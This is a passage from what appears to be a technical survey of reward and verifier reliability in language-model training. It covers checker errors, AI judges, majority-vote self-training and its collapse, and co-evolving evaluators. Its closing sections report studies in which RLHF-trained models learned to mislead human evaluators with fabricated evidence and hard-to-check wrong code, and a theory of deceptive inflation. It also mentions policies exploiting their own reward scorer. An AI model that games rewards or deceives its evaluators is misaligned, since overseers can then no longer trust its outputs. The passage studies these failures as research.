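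Answer checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. One of the four configurations treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. This tolerance is reasonable for a measured length, but it also makes the checker accept 10,001 when the answer to a counting problem is 10,000. The error is systematic because it occurs every time.

### Test suites and proof checkers

Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong fixes, because a fix can pass every test and still fail on inputs the tests don't cover. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated search found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. But the type of error can depend on who writes the tests. When language models wrote additional tests to cover missing inputs, 61.9% of their tests were defective and rejected the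 reference fix.

A carefully built checker can also make few errors, with about as many false acceptances as false rejections. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) audited an automatic checker for scientific tasks that an agent carries out at a command line. Two people judged one valid and one invalid result for each of 100 tasks, without seeing the labels. The checker accepted 2 of the 100 results they agreed were invalid and rejected 2 of the 100 they agreed were valid. With samples this small, each true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%. The researchers made the invalid results by altering valid ones, so these errors may be easier to catch than the mistakes of a policy in training.

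A proof checker, such as the kernel of Lean, a language for writing mathematics formally, verifies every step of a proof but does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks of formal problems that produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and statements that were impossible to prove. A policy can earn a reward for a trivial statement without solving the intended problem, and it earns none for an unprovable statement even if it could have solved the intended problem.

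The software around the kernel can also fail. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tested its acceptance check with deliberately invalid submissions, such as proofs that assume extra axioms, alter the statement or give a familiar name a new meaning. The tests found two errors. The check wrongly rejected a kind of abbreviation that the problem template defined, and it wrongly accepted a submission that used new notation to redefine something.

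### AI judges

An AI judge can score almost any text, including essays and explanations that no program could check. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a judge with a rule-based checker on 500 answers to MATH-500 problems. The checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while the judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. The judge even accepted a response in which the policy had misquoted the problem and then written only empty answer boxes.

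Cai and colleagues give these counts as shares of all 500 answers: 10.4% for the rule, and 16.2% and 33.6% for the judge. The error rates $\rho^-$ and $\rho^+$ are higher, because they divide by the right answers only and the wrong answers only. If $R$ of the 500 answers were right, the judge's Youden's index was

$$J = 1 - \frac{81}{R} - \frac{168}{500-R}.$$

With $R = 300$, the judge rejected 27% of the right answers and accepted 84% of the wrong ones, so $J = -0.11$. No value of $R$ makes $J$ larger than about 0.04, so the judge could hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones in this set, which is a worse problem than leniency.

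The LLM verifier that Cai and colleagues describe had an unusually hard job, because it has only 1.5 billion parameters and is given the problem and the solution but no answer key. The two larger models in Xu and colleagues' audit had the answer key, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. The researchers checked 200 of these acceptances and found one error. Not all judges lean towards accepting answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model for mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one calibration test but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

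A judge's error rate can also depend on which model it is judging. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a stronger one, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to see. This is a serious weakness in a self-improvement loop, because the generator is supposed to get stronger.

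On open-ended tasks, researchers often validate a judge by how often it agrees with people. Chen and colleagues cite agreement of about 80%, along with known biases towards longer answers, answers in a certain position and the judge's own writing. Agreement is different from accuracy. If people are right 90% of the time and a judge agrees with them 80% of the time, the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on whether it disagrees with people where they are right or where they are wrong.

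### From a person's judgement to a policy

Many training signals come from more than one source. In human-preference training, for example, people's comparisons reach the policy only through a reward model. An auditor therefore has to trace a score's provenance, the full chain of sources that produced it.

The feedback first loses information when the person records a verdict. An engineer may prefer fix B because fix A leaves a file open after an error, but the label is only "B". *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much of a written judgement they preserve, from the full critique down to a single number, with preference training at the bottom.

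The reward model loses more. Reward models usually treat the chance that a person prefers A to B as a function of the difference in their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose that 70% of labels favour A. The model fits them best when it scores A higher than B by $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The difference is the same whether 30% of the engineers always prefer B because they care about security, or every engineer prefers A but presses the wrong button 30% of the time. The team would want to respond differently in the two cases but can't tell them apart from the score. A policy that simply maximises the score will produce A every time, so in the first case the preference of the 30% disappears from its outputs.

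With pass/fail verdicts, the loss along a chain has a simple form. Cai and colleagues note that Youden's index is the determinant of the table of a verifier's error rates. Determinants multiply, so if each link's errors depend only on the verdict it receives,

$$J_{\text{chain}} = J_1 \times J_2.$$

If a person judges both right and wrong outputs correctly 90% of the time ($J_1 = 0.8$), and a reward model reproduces the person's verdict 80% of the time ($J_2 = 0.6$), the chain has an index of $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$. It accepts a right output with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. In practice, a reward model may do better than this by averaging out some of the person's random errors, but it will learn the person's systematic errors as if they were correct.

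AI output can enter such a chain at steps recorded as human work. A contractor can paste two fixes into a chatbot and submit its choice under their own name. The team then pays for a human judgment but gets one from an AI model it can't identify. Researchers also use models openly to process human data. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study, one model found users' complaints in real conversations and another decided which of them counted, discarding about half. People who reviewed a sample of the second model's decisions marked 86.1% as correct.

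### Correlated judges

A team that distrusts one judge may take a majority vote among several. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 98% of the time. But models that learned from similar data can make the same mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, Kohli (2026) found that the votes of nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

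The standard formula for the effective number of votes among $n$ equally correlated judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$, without a sign, is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Setting $n = 9$ and $n_{\text{eff}} = 2$ gives $\rho \approx 0.44$. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, which is about 2.3 here. A hundred more judges of the same kind would therefore add less than a third of a vote.

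A shared blind spot can produce this correlation. Suppose each of the nine judges is right 80% of the time overall, but all of them are always wrong on the same 10% of outputs and make independent mistakes on the rest. The correlation is then 0.44 and the effective number of votes is 2. The majority is right only 90% of the time, because voting removes nearly all the independent mistakes but none of the shared ones. The remaining errors are systematic, and a policy may learn to produce outputs that trigger them. The judges will also be unanimous on those outputs, so the team can't use disagreement to find them.

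Debate between judges doesn't necessarily help. Tayal and colleagues report that debate between models with the same biases tends to produce redundant agreement, and that current debate methods don't consistently beat simpler single-agent methods.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated use of one checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same prompt, though the difficulty of the prompt may explain part of it. By the formula, the eight verdicts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. If a checker can't read the notation of one right answer, it will probably reject the others in the group too, leaving GRPO with no training signal from that prompt.

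### What users know that judges miss

Feedback from a source with different information can add more than feedback from another judge. Some earlier work found user feedback too noisy to be of much use, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the AI judges in those evaluations partly caused this result. They had a model plant four kinds of errors, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail, in answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult prompts. The same model wrote the complaint that a user might make. Two other setups then revised each faulty answer, once with the complaint and once without. The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 real complaints from recorded conversations.

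| Data | Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the only revision that fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column covers only the cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other revision didn't. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw the user's question and both revisions but not the complaint. It could also declare a tie, so when it didn't prefer the fixed answer, it didn't necessarily prefer the faulty one.

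The results for real complaints are less certain than those for planted errors. The researchers used a model to decide whether each revision had fixed the problem, and compared its decisions with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints, so some of the judge's apparent failures on real complaints may be the model's mistakes about which revisions were fixed. This is less of a problem for planted errors, where the judge still missed 45.4% of Gemini's feedback-dependent fixes.

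Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model judges revisions less accurately when it can't fix the error itself. Gemini 3 Flash picked the correct one of two Qwen revisions 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the user's complaint. Errors in the second group may be harder for any judge, so the comparison doesn't prove a blind spot particular to Gemini. Either way, a team that uses an AI judge to decide whether user complaints improve the answers may throw away the complaints that contain information the judge lacks.

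### A ranking of sources

Chen and colleagues propose a ranking of feedback by reliability. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers come first, then execution feedback such as tests and compilers, then learned judges, and last a model's assessment of itself. They observe that systems with higher-ranked feedback show stronger self-improvement, and they call this "a qualitative pattern we observe throughout the corpus, not a measured law". They add that lower-ranked sources can score a wider range of tasks.

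The caveat is necessary because people use the sources for different tasks. Formal verifiers work in mathematics and programming, where progress is also easier to measure, so part of the pattern may come from the tasks. The ranking also compares broad families, whereas Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its family. A proof checker with a badly written statement can be worse than a good test suite, and the language models' defective tests were also execution feedback. The ranking does not place users and real-world outcomes separately, although users can supply information that a judge lacks.

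A fairer test trains the same model on the same problems and changes only the source of the scores. Cai and colleagues did this with a rule-based checker and their small judge. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 25.2% to 41.1% with the rule's scores and to 29.6% with the judge's. Training with the rule gave a higher average for all four models they trained, though by only 1.2 points for one of them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 12.6% to 15.9% with the rule and fell to 8.7% with the judge.

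## What happens when a model grades itself?

The feedback sources compared so far are all external to the model being trained. Several recent methods instead compute the reward from the model's own outputs, which takes few resources and works even on questions that have no written answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls such rewards intrinsic. The methods differ in how much outside information they still use.

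### Majority vote as the label

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) trains a model on test questions without using the answers. The model answers each question 64 times, a program extracts the final answers, and the most frequent one becomes the label. An output gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. A GRPO update then uses 32 of the outputs, and the updated model's answers determine new labels.

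People chose questions that each have one short answer and wrote the program that extracts and compares the answers, although nobody supplied the right ones. This work is easy to overlook in mathematics, but two good bug fixes rarely have the same text, so the software team would first have to define when two fixes count as the same vote.

On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% and Llama-3.1-8B from 4.6% to 10.0%. Training can lift a model above the accuracy of its original majority vote. In one run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points higher, because the labels improved along with the model.

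Some of these gains may have little to do with the labels. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, against 3.8% for a Llama model, so Qwen's training data probably included many of them. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average output also shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Outputs were limited to 3,072 tokens, so part of that model's gain may come from finishing answers that the limit used to cut off.

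### Wrong labels and right rewards

Suppose a policy answers a question eight times. Two outputs share a wrong answer, and the other six all give different answers, one of them correct. The shared wrong answer becomes the label, so the two outputs that match it wrongly get a reward of 1, and the correct output wrongly gets 0. The other five outputs are wrong and correctly get 0. Five of the eight rewards are therefore right even though the label is wrong, an effect that Zuo and colleagues call a "Lucky Hit".

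At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's labels were right, but 92% of its rewards were. When a label is right, all the rewards for that question are right too, so every error comes from the other 63% of questions. Write $m$ for the share of outputs that match a wrong label and $c$ for the share that are correct. If every question has the same number of outputs, then

$$0.37 + 0.63\,(1 - m - c) = 0.92,$$

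and $m + c$ averages about 0.13. The wrong answers were so scattered that few of them matched the label.

The untrained model answered about 13% of these questions correctly, so a rule that gave every output 0 would have been right about 87% of the time, close to the 92% reported here, and the model would have learned nothing from it. Youden's index is more informative. On any question with a wrong label, every correct output gets 0, so $\rho^- = 1$ and $J = -\rho^+$, which is never positive. In the example with eight outputs, $J = -2/7$. GRPO gives the two matching outputs an advantage of 1.73 each and gives the correct output and the five other wrong ones −0.58 each, so training on that question makes the shared wrong answer more probable.

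Improvement must therefore come from the questions with right labels, or from changes in behaviour that help regardless of the label. He and colleagues found an example of the second. They trained a small model on 32 problems chosen so that almost all the initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps none of the labels was right, yet scores on two other sets of problems rose. The labels can hardly have taught the model which answers were correct, so this gain resembles the gains from random rewards.

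### Confidence as the reward

A vote needs answers that can match. Intuitor, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, does without matching and rewards the model's confidence as it writes. He and colleagues give its reward, called self-certainty, as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's distribution for the next token is from $U$. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, while 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08. A model that gives all four tokens the same probability scores zero.

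The questions are the only input to this calculation that comes from outside the model. As with sharpening, the reward therefore helps only where the model's confidence already correlates with correctness.

Other rewards of this kind measure confidence in different ways, which matters in practice. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five intrinsic rewards, tuning the settings separately for each.

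| Reward | What can raise it without a better answer | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Any answer that the outputs share | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Any sharply peaked choice of tokens | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole output | Brevity, since every further token lowers the probability | Outputs became too short |
| Low entropy, meaning low uncertainty about the next token (two versions) | Repeating predictable words | Outputs filled up with repetition |

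Freezing the scorer doesn't solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, a policy learned to exploit a frozen copy's self-certainty after about 100 steps. It did not exploit a scorer that was updated along with it during the full 150 steps, but training on self-certainty also collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

### The model as its own judge

Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models in 2024. Such a model writes several responses to a prompt and grades them itself (Fu, Wang and colleagues, *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, 2026). Training makes the higher-graded responses more probable, and the new version of the model writes and grades the next round of responses.

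Outside information can enter through the grading instructions. The software team could tell its model to check that a fix leaves other features unchanged, a standard the model might not have applied unprompted. But the same model then decides whether its fix meets that standard, so the method depends on the generation-verification gap.

He et al. tested self-grading on the Countdown puzzle, in which a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Checking a finished expression should be much easier than finding one. The model graded its own expressions as correct or incorrect. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 and later settled above 0.5, while the true score kept rising. An instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from above 60% to above 80% with either of two grading prompts. The base version learned with only one of them, so the wording of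 the prompt can determine whether self-grading works at all. He et al. class this as an external reward because checking is easier than solving, but the grades still come from the model in training, and few tasks are as easy to check as arithmetic.

Self-grading is likely to get worse as problems get harder. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements, made outside training, in which a verifier with no answer key rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. A model that graded itself this way would lose about half of its rare successes on the problems where it most needs to improve.

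### Self-play

All three methods need a supply of questions. In self-play, one copy of the model (the proposer) writes them and another (the solver) answers them. The best-known systems, R-Zero and Absolute Zero, both start without human-written tasks but get their answers in different ways.

In R-Zero, according to He and colleagues, the solver learns from the majority vote among its own answers. The proposer gets the most reward for questions on which the solver's confidence is near 50%, and loses reward for repeating itself. The 50% target suits GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of answers with equal rewards, but a split vote also makes the majority label less reliable. A question with missing information can split the vote as a hard question does, and the proposer gets the same reward for both. After the original model's training, nothing outside the system checks the answers.

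Absolute Zero obtains its answers by running programs. When the proposer writes a program and an input, the interpreter runs the program to produce the output that the solver has to predict, so the answer doesn't depend on either copy's opinion. However, running the program doesn't show whether the task is useful. The bug-fixing model could practise in a similar way by breaking working code and repairing it, with the original program as the reference. It would then practise on the kinds of bugs it tends to invent, which may differ from those that customers report.

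### How self-generated rewards collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority-vote labels and once with true answers. The two runs did about equally well at first. Later, the majority-vote run's reward kept rising while its test scores and reward accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy in one such run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for drifting and the number of outputs per question, but performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. A run that combined the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

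Their theory shows where the vote leads. Let $p_k$ be the probability that an output gives the majority answer after round $k$, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty for drifting from the previous round's model. If each round reached the best policy for its reward, the odds of the majority answer would grow by a constant factor:

$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer with a 40% probability rises to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three rounds. Real training takes longer because each update makes only part of this change. The calculation is the same whether or not the answer is right. As long as the majority answer stays the same, the policy moves towards giving it every time.

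He et al. looked for this effect by training a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with low entropy as the reward. On 22 of them, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only increased its confidence in that answer. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

The same process explains the fall in reward accuracy. 92% of TTRL's rewards could be right when only 37% of its labels were because the wrong answers were scattered. As training makes the outputs converge, $m$ approaches 1 on every question with a wrong label, and all the rewards for that question become wrong. Once the model's answers to each question all agree, reward accuracy equals label accuracy.

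A policy can also become consistent by ignoring the question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of problems. On two of the sets, the model roughly matched the best scores of a model trained on true answers. On the hardest set, DAPO, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the score that training on true answers eventually reached, and then declined sharply. The collapsed model wrote near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. This maximises the reward, since identical answers always win the vote.

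The collapse coincided with a sudden jump in the reward and in the model's distance from its starting point. A team can detect both without an answer key, but only after the damage has begun. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, using a small validation set with true answers to find when performance peaks. Those answers help decide when to stop training but don't change the labels used in it.

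Small training sets seem safer. When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems, performance stayed stable, while sets of 512 or more led to collapse. They suggest that the model overfits to a few problems without changing its general behaviour much. This fits TTRL's success on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Success on a test set is therefore poor evidence that the method would work on a large training corpus.

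He and colleagues also propose choosing a base model by its time to collapse, since the models that lasted longest gained most from later training on true answers. They define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Calculating reward accuracy requires the true answers, so this measure does too, although they describe it as needing none.

### Losses that averages hide

A model can lose abilities while its average score rises. Suppose it solves one problem 60% of the time and another 30%. Majority-vote training could move these rates to 100% and 0%. The average rises from 45% to 50%, but the model no longer solves the second problem.

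Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study in which majority-vote training across three models made them lose the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gain it for only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. Song and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with pass@k falling for large $k$. A team that tracks only the average would miss these losses, so it needs results for each problem before and after training.

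Several researchers have tried to make the vote more reliable. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards the spread of answers, which helps show how far to trust the winner. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the consensus is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out others. These changes help when the majority is weak, but they can't detect a wrong answer on which nearly all the outputs agree. Gupta and Joshi conclude that stabilisers without an outside signal only delay collapse. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there is still no formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

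### Guarantees for self-rewarding

Fu and colleagues claim the first rigorous guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, which seems hard to reconcile with these collapses. They use the log-probability self-reward and the coverage coefficient $C$ from Huang and colleagues' sharpening theory, but recompute both for the current model in every round. The coefficient in round $t$, $\kappa_t$, is large when the model's most probable output still has a low probability. They prove that in the worst case a single round with $n$ samples fails at a rate of at least about $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi| / n}$, ignoring smaller factors, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce. Over many rounds, the effect of a poor initial model shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

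Repetition helps because it turns a small initial lead into a large one. With a penalty weight of 1, for example, each ideal round squares the model's probabilities and rescales them. If the top two outputs start at 0.41 and 0.40, the first is only 1.025 times as probable as the second. That ratio grows to 2.2 after five rounds and to more than 500 after eight.

But the output at 0.41 may be the wrong one. Fu and colleagues count a round as a failure when the new model gives its most probable output a probability of 0.5 or less. A model that answered "7" to every question with complete certainty would have $\kappa = 1$ and would never fail by this definition. The theorems guarantee that a model becomes confident, and the collapse experiments found the same result.

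The assumptions are demanding too. The class of models must contain the ideal policy for each objective, and the most probable output must keep a positive margin over the second most probable. The top output's probability must also stay above some constant $c$ for every prompt in every round, including the first. This means $\kappa_0$ can be at most $1/c$, so the promised recovery from a poor start applies only to starts that already meet this minimum. For long outputs the minimum is tiny. If the model gives each of 500 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole output has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, and the single-round result would require roughly $10^{23}$ samples.

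The theory also does not cover a model that writes grades for its own outputs, as in Yuan and colleagues' method. A written grade and a log-probability can rank the same two outputs in opposite orders.

### How much outside checking is enough

Developers can keep most of the convenience of self-generated labels and add a limited outside check. JURY-RL takes the majority answer and rewards it only if it is proved in Lean. Gupta and Joshi report that this method matched training on true answers for three models. One of them averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks with proof checks and 35.56 with true answers. The check was imperfect, because software first had to translate each answer into a formal statement, and 15.5% of the answers that passed were wrong. The method also works only for problems that someone can state formally.

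True answers for a minority of questions can be enough to prevent collapse if the team chooses the questions well. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted them, but not when they picked problems at random. Targeting probably helps because more of the labels go to questions where the majority answer is wrong. One study found that this was the case for about 26% of MATH-500 questions. Labels for a random fifth of the questions would correct about 5 of those 26 percentage points and leave 21, while perfect targeting would correct 20 and leave 6. Real targeting falls in between, because the team doesn't know in advance which majority answers are wrong, and the model's confidence doesn't reliably identify mistakes it makes confidently.

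Even an unreliable check can help if its errors are scattered. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes with each round and uses a tool to adjust the vote. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the answers that paper's verifier approved were right. Giving approved answers extra weight still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

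A hypothetical vote shows how this is possible. Of 64 outputs, 12 share a wrong answer, 9 give the right answer, and the other 43 each give a different wrong answer. The tool approves 6 of the right outputs, 3 of the 12 that share a wrong answer, and 10 of the other 43, so only 6 of its 19 approvals (32%) are correct. If an approved output counts as three votes, the right answer gets $3 + 18 = 21$ votes and the popular wrong answer gets $9 + 9 = 18$. The ten other mistaken approvals don't change the result because each supports a different answer. In the actual experiments, discarding every unapproved output gave worse results than plain voting, presumably because the tool missed many right answers.

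This evidence comes from mathematics, where answers are short and can often be checked. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Chen and colleagues find the same shift to outside checks in related work on models that revise their own answers without training. Almost every new system in their survey bases its criticism on something external, such as running code or looking up a source.

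### Evaluators that change with the agent

A fixed outside check can become uninformative as a system improves, which is a reason to let the evaluator change too. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, a system that does this for an agent's harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model whose parameters stay fixed). RuHarness reads the records of failed runs and writes criteria that describe recurring mistakes. A judge then marks each run against the criteria without knowing whether the run succeeded. RuHarness bases its next changes on the criteria that best separate successes from failures and account for failures that other criteria miss. Criteria for mistakes that no longer occur go dormant.

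RuHarness's critic suggests what to repair, but the system adopts a change only if it raises the agent's score by more than a set threshold on separate validation tasks. A bad criterion wastes effort, but success is still measured by the validation score. With a Qwen3.5 model, RuHarness averaged 53.7 on unseen tasks, against 49.2 for the best competing method and 44.2 for the unchanged agent. Its lead over the best competitor was 4.5 points on unseen tasks and only 1.7 points on the tasks used for improvement, so the benefit does not look like overfitting to the latter.

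*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives the evaluator more influence. The system searches over versions of an agent's code, and its evaluators are agents in the same search. In each epoch of the search, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents while challengers compete to replace it. The system compares these evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with objective or human labels. The anchor for code review contains patches that people accepted or rejected, and the one for proof grading contains human grades.

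The comparison also allows for luck by rating each evaluator on a cautious lower estimate of its success rate. At the 5% level, a challenger with 9 correct verdicts out of 10 would rate about 0.64 and lose to an incumbent with 80 out of 100, which would rate about 0.73. After replacing an evaluator, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old one, because mixing them with the new scores would compare agents by two different standards.

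On DeepSWE, a software benchmark, the resulting coder passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the coder from a search with fixed evaluation. Both searches also ran the benchmark's own tests, so the result supports adding a changing reviewer to an outside check, but not replacing the check with a reviewer.

The anchor is also limited, because a better score on old patches or human-written papers doesn't guarantee better judgement of the agents' new outputs. Iacob and colleagues address this by collecting outputs that a replaced evaluator had accepted and rewarding its successors for rejecting them. In paper review, this produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human-written and AI-written papers. But the method assumes that the collected papers deserved rejection, which nobody checked. Equal strictness is also correct only if the two groups of papers are equally good.

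Paper writing is also where the system has the weakest outside check on its agents. The reviewer is anchored to real acceptance decisions, but no comparable labels exist for the papers the writer produces. Co-evolved writers raised their acceptance rate with a panel of AI reviewers from 21.8% to 40.5%. That increase could come from better papers or from papers that exploit faults common to AI reviewers. Telling the two apart would require human reviews of the same papers.

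## Which failures can the learner see?

Human reviewers of those papers would find some faults and miss others, as would every evaluator in a feedback loop. The policy can learn from a failure only if the failure occurs during training and the evaluator notices it and scores it lower than better behaviour.

### Failures that don't occur in training

If a failure has probability $q$ in each output, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent samples is $1-(1-q)^n$. A 1-in-1,000 failure has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, and the software team needs about 3,000 samples to raise that chance to 95%. If customers later request a million fixes, the same failure will occur about 1,000 times.

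This assumes that the model meets the same situations in training and in use. Suppose one kind of fix corrupts data only in very large databases, and all the training bugs come from small programs. The failure then never occurs in training. Sampling more fixes for the same bugs won't reveal it, so the team needs different bugs.

When the tests reject a rare failure, GRPO pushes the policy strongly away from it, whereas rejection-sampling fine-tuning only leaves it out of the training data.

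### What people miss under time pressure

A policy trained on human preferences can raise its reward by making wrong answers harder to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They tried two reward models for it, one trained on general preferences from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments.

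Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs without knowing whether they came from before or after preference training, and earned more for correct verdicts. Each task covered 250 questions.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
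|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Undecided evaluators counted as rejecting the output. This added errors on correct outputs and may help explain an error rate above 50% on a choice between two answers, but it can't explain the rise in wrong acceptances.

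The evaluators tried at least as hard after training. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). But the later wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. In the question task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was probably responsible.

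The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback, because the experiment didn't use a reward model trained on people's judgments. The researchers instead imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding programs for passing the two easiest tests, after observing that evaluators mostly wrote simple ones. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators.

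Later experiments on persuasion give mixed support. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) finds that rewarding a model only for how far it shifts beliefs substantially increases misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, because the reward doesn't depend on how the model causes the shift. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), supervised training on persuasive examples increased a misaligned model's effect on attitudes by about 0.3 standard deviations, but later preference optimisation had no measurable further effect. That study was not preregistered. It measured attitudes rather than error detection, so it doesn't directly contradict Wen and colleagues.

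### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

More time doesn't help if the evidence is missing. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse evaluators who see only an observation, such as a log file, and form a belief about the events behind it. The reward model then learns how good the events look to the evaluator instead of how good they are. Let $J$ be a policy's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent value. If $E^+$ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the policy's results and $E^-$ the average amount of underestimation, then

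$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

If the policy that looks best is not truly the best, it has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. Either its overestimates are larger, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or its underestimates are smaller and its true value is lower, which they call overjustification. Neither definition requires intent. The theorem assumes that events fully determine the observation, and that evaluators prefer whatever they expect to be more valuable, with some random error.

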